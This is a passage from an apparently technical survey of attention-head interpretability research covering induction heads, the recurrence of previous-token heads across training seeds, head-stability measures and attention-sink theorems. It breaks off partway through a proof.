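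"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference (the loss at position 50 minus the loss at position 500) jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The difference then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in large and small models alike. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

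From this they hypothesised that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They called their evidence preliminary and organised it into six arguments. The most basic is the coincidence in time, which they observed at every model size. This is weak evidence of causation because they trained all the models on the same tokens in the same order, apart from some runs on a different dataset.

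Next, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the preceding token's key into the current one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number learned separately for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" performs the function of the previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such experiments matter because ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

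The ablations were the strongest argument. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning, by this measure, appeared to come from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism. They did not ablate their full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size.

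The three remaining arguments concerned whether the small-model findings extend to larger models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the researchers found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German, and another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one. The researchers also argued that the known mechanism could match similar tokens as easily as identical ones, and that measurements changed smoothly from small to large models, which suggests a common mechanism. These arguments make the hypothesis plausible for large models, but the causal evidence comes from small ones.

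### Three claims in the template

People often conflate three claims about induction heads: that they exist in every trained transformer with at least two layers, that they form in a fixed window of training, and that they cause most in-context learning. The table applies the template to each claim, with all trained transformers of at least two layers as the population. The ranges for existence and cause are illustrative because the original claims contain no thresholds. Where a claim concerns a distribution of prompts, δ could be 0.05.

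| Claim | Prompts | Heads selected (S) | Quantity (Q) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Repeated random tokens | The head with the highest prefix-matching score on one batch | Its score on a new batch | 0.75 ± 0.25 |
| Timing | Repeated random tokens | The highest-scoring head at each checkpoint | Training tokens seen when the top score starts to rise sharply | 3.75 ± 1.25 billion |
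| Cause | Prompts that call for in-context learning | All heads with a score above 0.5 | Share of in-context learning lost when they are ablated | 0.75 ± 0.25 |

The claims are largely logically independent. A model could acquire induction heads late in training, or it could have them and still learn from context mainly by other means. The causal claim is also ambiguous, because "in-context learning" could mean the token-loss difference or success at a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples.

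### Which models have induction heads

Evidence from ordinary language models supports the existence claim well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The number of heads in a model can't explain scores this far above chance. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found similar induction scores across 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and two induction heads. Its development looked much the same in three further seeds.

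Theory helps to explain the restriction to two or more layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly: at each position, output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Suppose that a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads and vectors of length $m$, and that it stores numbers with $p$ bits. To solve the task on all sequences of $n$ tokens, it needs

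$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can manage with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and its precision only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with symbols chosen by Bob, who puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

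$$0\ \ 1\ \ ?\ \ 0\ \ 0\ \ 1\ \ ?$$

The correct output at the end is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is 0, the bit that Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all tokens. Alice can compute her bits' contribution without knowing Bob's symbols and summarise it in about $mp$ bits per head. Bob then adds his own contribution and computes the answer. Because Bob could ask for any of the $k$ bits, Alice's message must contain at least $k$ bits in total, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$. This argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer can mix Bob's symbols into the vectors at Alice's positions.

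The theorem limits real models less than the paper's title suggests. A single layer the width of Pythia 70M's has 8 heads and vectors of 512 entries, so at 16 bits of precision $hmp$ is 65,536. For a sequence of 2,049 tokens, Alice needs to send only 1,024 bits, so the bound doesn't exclude a one-layer solution at that length. The absence of induction heads in ordinary one-layer models is better explained by the fact that a standard first-layer attention score can't depend on the token before the one attended to. The smeared-key experiment supports this explanation, since one layer was enough once the keys contained information about the previous token.

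Two layers are not sufficient either. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs can do basic induction, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to patterns that depend on any fixed number of preceding tokens. But these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that their two-layer models never formed induction heads when trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The models also formed none when trained on natural text in which only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

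They then varied repetition more precisely in 60 models trained on artificial text. One variable was frequency, the share of positions at which an earlier token A appears again. The other was reliability, the probability that the same B follows again. They fitted a boundary to the results:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this boundary the formula predicts a top prefix-matching score of 0.5. The required reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to these same small models, so its numbers may not hold for other sizes or contexts. Even so, these runs refute the claim that every trained transformer with two or more layers has an induction head.

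The training objective also affects induction heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on the Pile, but left out of the loss every token that a model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier pair (31.7% of the tokens). Their method, HAPAX, produced fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% under ordinary training. When they omitted the same number of tokens at random, accuracy was 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens they omitted.

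### When induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues also tested what determines the time of formation. They trained models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per training step) and context lengths, and took the moment when the top prefix-matching score began its steep rise as the point of formation. For batch size $B$ and context length $C$, the number of training tokens at that point was approximately

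$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Including model size did not significantly improve the prediction. For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. For 16 sequences of 128 tokens per step, it gives about 21 million.

Other measurements of Pythia roughly agree. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight checkpoints per model and saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. The formula marks the start of the rise, so widely spaced checkpoints should give a later date. Both dates fall before the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so that window can't be a constant of transformer training. It probably reflects the settings Olsson and colleagues used.

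The formula is a better candidate for a law than the fixed window because it predicts how the date will shift when the training settings change. It covers models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986. However, part of that correlation arises because both counts are a number of steps multiplied by the same tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter test would compare predicted and observed steps in new runs by another team. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds each and got similar dates, which is encouraging but does not replace that test.

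The formula also depends on the task. Aoyama and colleagues point out that longer contexts delayed the formation of induction heads in an artificial recall experiment. They suggest that in natural text, a longer context provides more repetition and more tokens per step, and that these benefits outweigh the difficulty of searching through it.

Recent theory suggests why heads can form abruptly but at no fixed time. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied a simplified one-layer model that has to find one informative token among noise. They varied the ratio of training sequences to vector length. In the simplest case, all heads share one attention pattern below a critical ratio and respond to different features of the data above it. The critical ratio depends on how strong each feature is and how heavily training penalises large weights. If features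 differ in strength, heads learn them one by one, starting with the strongest.

In a limiting case, the amount of data and the training time needed for specialisation depend on the same property of the loss. This links a threshold in data to a sudden change during training, but it also means the threshold moves when the data change. The calculation relies on an unproved assumption from statistical physics, though simulations supported it. Its one-layer model has no induction heads, and the accompanying experiments on small BERT models concern heads that track syntax. The theory therefore makes a universal window less plausible, but it is not a direct test of whether induction heads have one.

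### Whether induction heads cause in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, which carry a compact representation of the task a prompt demonstrates. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples to obscure the task. They then replaced one head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer.

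Yin and Steinhardt's main test used prompts with ten worked examples followed by a new question. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did, which seems to support the causal claim. But FV heads tend to have high induction scores too, around the 90th to 95th percentile, so ablating the top induction heads also removes some FV heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

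The token-loss difference gave a different result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads, although the gap narrowed with size. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had a clearly larger effect than the random baseline. The earlier disagreement therefore arose largely because two different measures shared a name. Even on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, these results show only that induction heads matter more than FV heads in some models, not that they account for most of the effect.

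Induction heads could still matter indirectly, by helping other heads to develop. Yin and Steinhardt saw many FV heads start as induction heads early in training, but no heads changed the other way. They speculated that induction helps models learn the FV mechanism. Ablating finished models can't test this idea, but HAPAX changes how models are trained.

Şahin and colleagues gave their models 34 tasks that call for a new answer instead of a copied one, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the HAPAX model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. In some tasks, the right answer appeared among the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model may have scored lower partly because it tends to copy wrong answers from the examples, so the gap doesn't prove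 that the HAPAX model is better at the underlying tasks. Both models acquired the ability to produce new answers at similar points in training, although the HAPAX model never went through the abrupt change.

This is strong evidence that learning such tasks doesn't require induction heads to form suddenly. It doesn't show that a model could learn them with no induction heads, since HAPAX weakened the heads without eliminating them. The main comparison also used only one seed per method. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters. When they recalculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, so the original jump mainly reflected copying.

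Feucht and colleagues found that copying involves two types of head. Token-level induction heads attend to the next token, while concept-level induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-level heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating the concept-level heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms but left nonsense copying intact. With 32 token-level heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but ablating token-level heads in Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

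The extent to which in-context learning depends on induction heads also varies with architecture, even among models with the same data and effective depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard model of 3 billion parameters with one that started shallow and grew by duplicating layers during training, and one that applied the same block of layers twice. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the other two models than in the standard one, although FV heads remained important.

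The causal claim fails as a general law, and evidence from few-shot tasks contradicts it in standard models above 1 billion parameters. The narrower claim that models need token-level induction heads to copy meaningless sequences is more promising. Feucht and colleagues' ablations support it in three of their four models. This claim is about groups of heads, because ablating a single head may have little effect. In *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the top induction head significantly reduced copying in three models but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family.

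### The domain of the existence claim

Of the three claims, only existence can be kept in roughly its original form, and it must be limited to a smaller set of models. These are language models with standard softmax attention in at least two layers. They must be trained with the usual loss on ordinary text, in contexts well above 16 tokens, and until well past the point where induction heads are predicted to form. In every such model, the head with the highest prefix-matching score on one batch of repeated random tokens should score at least 0.5 on a new batch.

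The models examined so far fit this claim, but they share much of their design and training text, and most studies tested only one seed per model. The claim doesn't cover whether the previous-token heads that supply the marks appear at the same time in every seed. It also doesn't establish that a head that scores well on random tokens will copy equally well when the tokens are common or rare.

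## Which facts about heads survive retraining

Induction heads need previous-token heads in an earlier layer, so do previous-token heads also appear in every training run, and at the same time? To find out, a researcher first has to decide when a head in one model counts as the same head in another. Matching labels aren't enough, because "layer 4, head 2" in one run of Pythia 14M may have no more in common with "layer 4, head 2" in another run than with any other head in that layer.

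### Why a head's number is arbitrary

Because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, their order makes no difference. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, show this for the usual implementation with a single output matrix. Write $z^1$ and $z^2$ for the weighted averages of values that two heads produce at some token, and $W_O^1$ and $W_O^2$ for their blocks of the output matrix. Then

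$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z^1\\ z^2\end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 z^1 + W_O^2 z^2 = \begin{pmatrix} W_O^2 & W_O^1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z^2\\ z^1\end{pmatrix}$$

Renumbering the heads in a layer doesn't change the function the layer computes, as long as each head's matrices move with its number. A layer of Pythia 160M has 12 heads, which can be numbered in about 479 million equivalent ways, and training favours none of them. In models where groups of heads share keys and values, a renumbering must keep the heads in each group together.

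Each layer works on the output of the one before, so swapping two layers would usually change what the model computes. A head's layer may therefore be informative, but it is not obvious which layer of a 24-layer model corresponds to layer 3 of a 6-layer model.

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives the example of a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of Pythia 14M that connect nouns to their modifiers. Nobody should expect the heads with the same numbers to do this in a retrained copy, so it is unclear what the finding predicts about other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence", which are ways that heads or circuits in different models might be alike. The examples below apply these axes to previous-token heads.

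| Axis | What the heads have in common | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Every run has a head that passes on the identity of the preceding token |
| Developmental | When they form | In every run, this head forms after about 2 billion training tokens |
| Positional | Their absolute or relative depth | In every run, this head is about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | Their connections to other components | In every run, induction heads in later layers use this head's output |
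| Configurational | Their place in the space of weights or activations | In every run, this head's matrices lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott considers function the minimal standard, and probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. Matching on the other axes makes a deeper similarity more plausible. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, but Trott knew of no study that had tested them on the configurational axis.

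### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott then tested timing and position on previous-token heads. They are simple and probably useful to any model that predicts text, so if even these heads did not recur, there would be little hope for more complicated ones. The test covered nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 checkpoints. Most of these came from the first 1,000 steps, and the last three were at steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Every model processed the same sentences from ten English stories. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score was the average attention weight on the previous token:

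$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. If a head gives the previous token weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in a sentence of four tokens, $R_h$ is 0.8. To follow a model through training, Trott took the highest score among all its heads at each checkpoint.

In models of all four sizes, this top score started to rise at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve relating the score to the training step explained 95% of the variation across all sizes, seeds and checkpoints. On average, the score's trajectories had a correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores.

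This is good evidence that the heads form during the same stage of training, but it does not show precisely when. Most of the checkpoints come before the rise and the last three long after it, so models whose scores jumped at somewhat different times would still fit a shared curve well. On Trott's curve, the onset falls between steps 512 and 2,000, a fourfold range.

The differences between sizes are harder to interpret. Pythia 14M has 24 heads and Pythia 410M has 384, so the larger model has more chances of a high top score. This could account for part of its earlier onset and higher peak.

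The heads' position was much less consistent across models. In Pythia 14M, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was some evidence of a peak in the middle layers, and heads in later layers gave the previous token less attention on average. When Trott used a different measure, such as the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current one, the results on position also changed, but the results on timing did not.

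The study's main limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that it measured heads' attention patterns but not their effects. It therefore shows that an attention pattern recurs across seeds, but not that the heads with that pattern serve the same function.

*Start Making Sense(s)* used a different measure and also found that heads developed at about the same time across seeds, but not always in the same layer. It measured how much attention an ambiguous noun gives to the word that settles its meaning, such as "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb", at all 154 checkpoints of the nine Pythia 14M seeds. The largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, whichever layer the head was in. The head that gave the most attention to the settling word was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Two seeds would therefore have this head in the same layer about half the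 time, compared with one time in six if heads formed in random layers.

However, the two studies are not independent. They used the same models, and a previous-token head would score well on both measures because the clarifying word in these sentences comes directly before the noun. In the main release of Pythia 14M, one of the two strongest heads mostly attended to the previous token. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended to "of" instead of "friendly". The paper's ablations also covered only the main releases. Nobody has yet shown that the layer 4 heads found in some seeds play the same role in their models as the layer 3 heads do in others.

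### Comparing whole attention patterns

Both studies looked for heads with a function chosen in advance. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all heads, whatever their function. They trained 1,210 models from scratch, using 26 configurations of a GPT-2-style model. Twenty-four of the configurations had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, either MLPs or none, and either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. They trained each of these 50 times with different seeds. The other two configurations were 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, one for each algorithm, which they trained five times each.

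To score a head $h$ in one model, Bali and colleagues compared it with each head $g$ in the same layer of a second model. They ran both models on the same prompt, turned each head's attention pattern into one long list of weights and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is 1 if the patterns are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. They averaged the similarity over a set $P$ of 100 prompts and kept only the best match in the layer. Finally, they averaged the best matches over the other $N-1$ retrained models:

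$$\text{stability}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\text{other models}}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_g(p)\big)$$

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1, about 0.70 in layer 5, and higher again in the last layers. This dip was typical of the deeper models, those with 8 or 12 layers. Their least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through, and the gap between their most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models.

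Unstable heads do not seem to be less important than stable ones. When Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, the less stable heads in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions than stable heads in the same layer, though the correlations were small and noisy.

Stability also depended on how the models were trained. Layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all ten configurations with 8 or 12 layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.84. The 2-layer models provide no evidence either way, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The negative correlations suggested that limiting the growth of the weights might make heads more stable. AdamW does this through a form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Heads were clearly more stable with AdamW than with Adam in the 8- and 12-layer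 models with MLPs and in all models without MLPs, while the quality of the models' predictions hardly changed. The matched sets of models differed only in the algorithm, so this comparison is an experiment rather than just a correlation. However, AdamW affects all the weights, so the result does not show that the query matrices were the cause.

### How best-match scores can mislead

Taking the best match avoids the numbering problem, but it can make two models look more alike than they are, partly because several heads in one model can match the same head in the other. If a layer has seven previous-token heads and one first-token head in one run, and one previous-token head and seven first-token heads in the next, every head has a perfect match and the layer scores 1.0, even though the mix of heads is very different. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their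 neighbours more than heads in middle layers do. Duplicates may therefore have raised the scores in early and late layers and exaggerated the dip between them. One-to-one matching would avoid this problem.

The number of candidate heads also affects how close the match is, because the best of 16 will usually be closer than the best of 8. This may be why the gap between the most and least stable layers was slightly narrower in the 16-head models.

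Even heads that behave quite differently have some similarity, especially on short prompts. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second has only two options. If one head spreads its attention evenly and another attends only to the previous token, their cosine similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{n}}$$

This automatic similarity is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, and they attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens. At least part of it could instead come from the drop in automatic similarity. Subtracting the score that mismatched heads get at each length would separate the two effects.

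The score also doesn't measure what heads write, so the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small could count as a good match despite their opposite effects.

Best-match scoring can also hide agreement. If a head in layer 3 does a job in half the runs and a head in layer 4 does it in the rest, comparing heads only within the same layer misses the match in about half the pairs of runs. Bali and colleagues checked for this by allowing matches from any layer. The scores rose only slightly and the overall trend was similar, so movement between layers explains little of the dip. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer, although heads in middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

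Another possibility is that two heads in one run share a job that a single head does in another. Neither would match the single head well, even if their combined output were the same. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across runs than the heads that write to it, which fits this explanation. However, they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

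### Position in models from different developers

Retrained copies at least share an architecture and a dataset. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different developers but both have 32 layers of 32 heads. This makes it possible to compare heads with the same layer and number. The comparison used a signal for detecting hallucinations, which here means statements that the source material does not support. For each head, the signal is

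$$\frac{\text{average weight on prompt tokens}}{\text{average weight on prompt tokens} + \text{average weight on answer tokens so far}}$$

A low value means that the head is attending mainly to the answer rather than the source, which can be a sign of hallucination. In one example, the two models described a restaurant from a table of data. Both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although the table showed it was closed on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the correlation between the two models' values across all 1,024 head positions was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had close to the highest possible value in Llama-2-7B and a value near zero in Mistral-7B. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.19 across 104 hallucinated words that the two models had in common.

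The low head-by-head correlation between models confirms that a list of head coordinates from one model is useless in another, but we would expect that anyway because heads are numbered arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence that layers differ between models. If most of the variation is between heads in the same layer, two models could have the same average value in every layer and still have a low correlation head by head.

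*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) summarised each head's attention over 170 documents and grouped each model's heads into ten bins by relative depth, so a head's number within its layer no longer mattered. The average correlation between the resulting profiles was 0.78 for models from the same family that differed in size or version, 0.82 for models from different families with the same architecture, and only 0.37 for models with different architectures. Shuffling each model's heads before grouping them reduced the correlation to zero. The way attention varies with rough depth therefore carries over between models with the same architecture, even though exact coordinates do not. These profiles summarise attention, so they do not show that heads at the same depth do the same jobs.

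Bar-Shalom and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by building a monitor, LEMON, that does not rely on head numbers. They trained it on some models and tested it on others. Across 16 models, it detected hallucinations and attempts to bypass safety rules better than earlier methods, beating the best of them by up to 14 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It also did better than a procedure that first matched heads between models and then applied an ordinary classifier. The models therefore seem to share useful attention signals, though in different places. However, LEMON also receives the probabilities of the generated tokens, so its success may not come from attention alone.

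### Circuits that outlast their heads

A head's function can change even within a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks, including completing the Mary and John sentences, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion.

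Heads did not always keep these roles. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one was in layer 5, and it lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 acquired more of it. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable throughout.

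Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the model was still solving the Mary and John task in the same way. They divided the circuit into three steps and, for each step, compared the effect of ablating the expected type of head with the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and the heads that directly change the names' logits for more than 70%. These shares stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed, in all the models they tested from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

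These interventions provide evidence about function and about the relational axis, since they show that the same types of head continue to feed into one another. But the study covered only one family of models, with one run per size, and its tasks were simple enough for small models to solve. Harder tasks may allow more than one solution.

The circuits also differed between models. The larger models used heads that detect a repeated name directly, but Pythia 160M did not. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token the model is about to repeat, hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they lower the logit of the right name, but help in Pythia because they lower the logit of the wrong one. A claim about a head's function therefore has to specify whether it concerns what the head does in general or what it contributes to a particular task.

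### What one can predict about a new run

The best-supported prediction about a new copy of Pythia 160M, trained with another seed, is that a head that attends strongly to the previous token should begin to form between steps 512 and 2,000. Anyone with the checkpoints could test this prediction, and it could easily fail. It applies to a narrow range of training setups, though, because all the Pythia models share a batch size, a context length and a source of text. Changing the first two shifts when induction heads form, and may do the same for previous-token heads.

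Predictions about function also have support, but the evidence does not yet include tests of effects across many seeds. Trott covered many seeds but measured only attention, while Tigges and colleagues tested effects in only one run of each model size. Ablating the strongest previous-token head in each existing seed and measuring whether induction suffers would fill part of this gap.

Predictions about a head's position have to be looser. No one can predict which number a head will have. For Pythia 14M, one could predict that the strongest previous-token head will be in layer 3 or 4, and a new seed with that head in layer 6 would count against the claim. For other models, the evidence probably supports predicting only a range of relative depth, and only within the same architecture. A general claim about heads should therefore identify them by what they do, as the selection rule in the template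 does, and treat their depth as a separate prediction.

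## Two theorems about softmax attention

The evidence for the claims about induction heads and previous-token heads comes from the models researchers have examined so far, and the next model could be an exception. Two other claims about heads have mathematical proofs. The sink theorem explains why some heads must put nearly all their attention on the first token of a text. The dispersion theorem limits how much attention a head can give to any single token as texts get longer. Each theorem holds for every model that satisfies its assumptions, but whether heads in real language models satisfy them is an open question.

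### Heads that rest on the first token

An attention sink is a token that receives much of a head's attention although its content seems unimportant. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special token that marks the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured how common sinks are in the Llama 3.1 models. The start token received an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

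Sinks can form without a special start token. Barbero and colleagues also trained models with about 120 million parameters and counted a head as forming a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. When the training sequences had no fixed start token, 65% of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first. When every sequence began with one, 91% did. Removing the start token at test time from the models trained with it eliminated almost all the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so these models had learned to depend on that token.

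The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. The head can then leave the residual stream almost unchanged by attending to a token for which its OV part writes almost nothing. Suppose the OV part writes a vector of length 0.01 for the start token and of length 1 for every other token. If the head puts a weight of 0.99 on the start token, its output has length at most 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.02. Researchers call this a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing.

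*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with nearly all its weight on one token can produce a no-op only if that token's value vector is close to zero, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large vector. In principle, a head could also produce a no-op by spreading its attention so that the tokens' contributions cancel, but the single heads trained in that study all developed a sink.

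Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in a first-layer head of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the text they examined, the head's value vector was longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the start token.

Other heads switch on or off depending on the type of text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active when it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant when it adds very little. In Llama 2-7B, they found a head that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends mostly to the first token. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the model's loss on code but hardly affected the loss on prose. They featured this head because it was easy to interpret when it was active and when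 it was dormant, so we can't infer from it how many sinks work this way.

### A task that requires a sink

These examples show that heads use sinks as no-ops, but they don't show whether a head could do the same job without one. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) designed a task in which a head cannot do that job without a sink.

Each input is a sequence of vectors that begins with a fixed start token. One later token, at a random position, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. The first three entries of each vector show which type of token it is. The remaining entries, at least two of them, hold content drawn at random from a continuous distribution, except that the start token's content is always zero. The model must output the average of all the vectors after the start token, including the trigger, when it is at the trigger,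 and zero at every other position.

For example, suppose the start token is followed by an ordinary token (0, 0, 1, 0.6, −0.2) and then a trigger (0, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4). The correct output is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at the trigger and zero at the two earlier positions. This resembles a head that is active only on certain tokens, such as the apostrophe head.

Ran-Milo measures a model's loss by its largest error at any position in any possible sequence. The theorem for one layer concerns a single softmax head with no MLP and no residual stream. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure rate $\delta$, however small, there is a loss threshold $\eta > 0$ such that every model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies

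$$\Pr\big(A_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ at every non-trigger position } i\big) \ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $A_{i1}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to the start token. The proof relies on the head having only one OV part. The OV part can't erase the content of ordinary tokens when the output should be zero, because it must pass on the same content when the trigger appears.

Suppose, to reach a contradiction, that models with an arbitrarily small loss $\eta$ could still give other tokens a substantial share of their attention at some position before the trigger. The argument has five steps:

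1. At the first position, the head can attend only to the start token, and the correct output is zero. The vector that the OV part writes for the start token therefore has a length of at most $\eta$.
2. In a sequence that begins with the start token and one ordinary token, the output at the second position must also be close to zero. The ordinary token can therefore contribute at most $2\eta$. Adding more tokens only lowers its weight, so this limit also holds in longer sequences. A similar argument with three tokens shows that an ordinary token contributes at most $4\eta$ to a later ordinary position. This rules out large contributions that cancel each other.
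3. If an ordinary token has a weight of at least $\gamma$, the OV part must write a vector no longer than $4\eta/\gamma$ for it. By assumption, this happens with a fixed probability, so the OV part nearly erases a whole range of tokens. Some pairs of tokens in this range differ substantially in one content entry and in nothing else.
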